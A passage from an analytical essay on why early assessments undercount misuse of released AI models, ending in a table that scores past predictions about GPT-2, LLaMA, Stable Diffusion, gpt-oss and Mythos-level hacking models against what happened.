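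Assessments made soon after a release can also undercount misuse. If cases take an average of a year to happen and come to light, and the rate of new cases declines steadily, only 8% of the eventual total will be known after one month, 22% after three months and 86% after two years. Lambert drew his first conclusion about GLM-5.3 after little more than a month, and the senators who wrote to Meta about LLaMA had three months of evidence.

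The NCSC's own statements show the delay. In September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the agency said the rise had begun in September. Already in August, researchers cited in Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) had said that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since handing routine work to AI, though other causes could have contributed.

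Precautions that work also remove the evidence that they were needed. If a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw before criminals find it, there is no attack to count, and the original warning looks exaggerated. There would also be no attack if the precaution had been unnecessary, so a developer can't treat the absence of attacks as proof that its precautions worked. A better test would compare attacks on software that the partners examined with attacks on similar software that nobody examined, once capable open models were available. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

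### Predictions and outcomes

The confidence in the last column is a judgement about the verdict, given these gaps.

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will automate spam and phishing with GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | No known campaign used GPT-2, but later models wrote much of the world's spam | Wrong about the model, right about the technology | Fairly high for the model, high for the technology |
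| Cheap machine-written text will make propaganda far more effective (a common fear from 2019) | Propagandists adopted AI and published more, with little sign of greater reach | Mostly failed so far | Medium |
| The LLaMA leak will bring a wave of personalised spam (Ladish, 2023) | Nobody traced a wave to LLaMA, and no logs exist | Not supported | Low to medium |
| Stable Diffusion's net benefit will be "immensely positive" (Mostaque, 2022) | Offenders used it for child abuse images and sexual fakes of real people | Serious harm underrated, net effect unmeasured | High for the harm |
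| gpt-oss will not significantly advance dangerous abilities (OpenAI, 2025) | PromptLock was a demonstration, and no major attack has been traced to gpt-oss | Holds so far | Low to medium |
| Models that fail hard hacking tests add little risk (implied by several releases) | Attackers combined cheap, middling models with frameworks such as Artex | Harm underrated | High that attacks rose, medium that open weights mattered |
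| The spread of Mythos-level hacking could have severe effects (Anthropic, April 2026) | Flaws and attacks increased, but infrastructure did not collapse | Too early to score | Low |
| Open-weight Mythos in April would have been "fine" (Lambert, autumn 2026) | Lambert doubted the word within weeks | Too vague to score | Low |
| Open models will help someone carry out a biological attack (a common fear from 2023) | No publicly known case | Unresolved | Very low |
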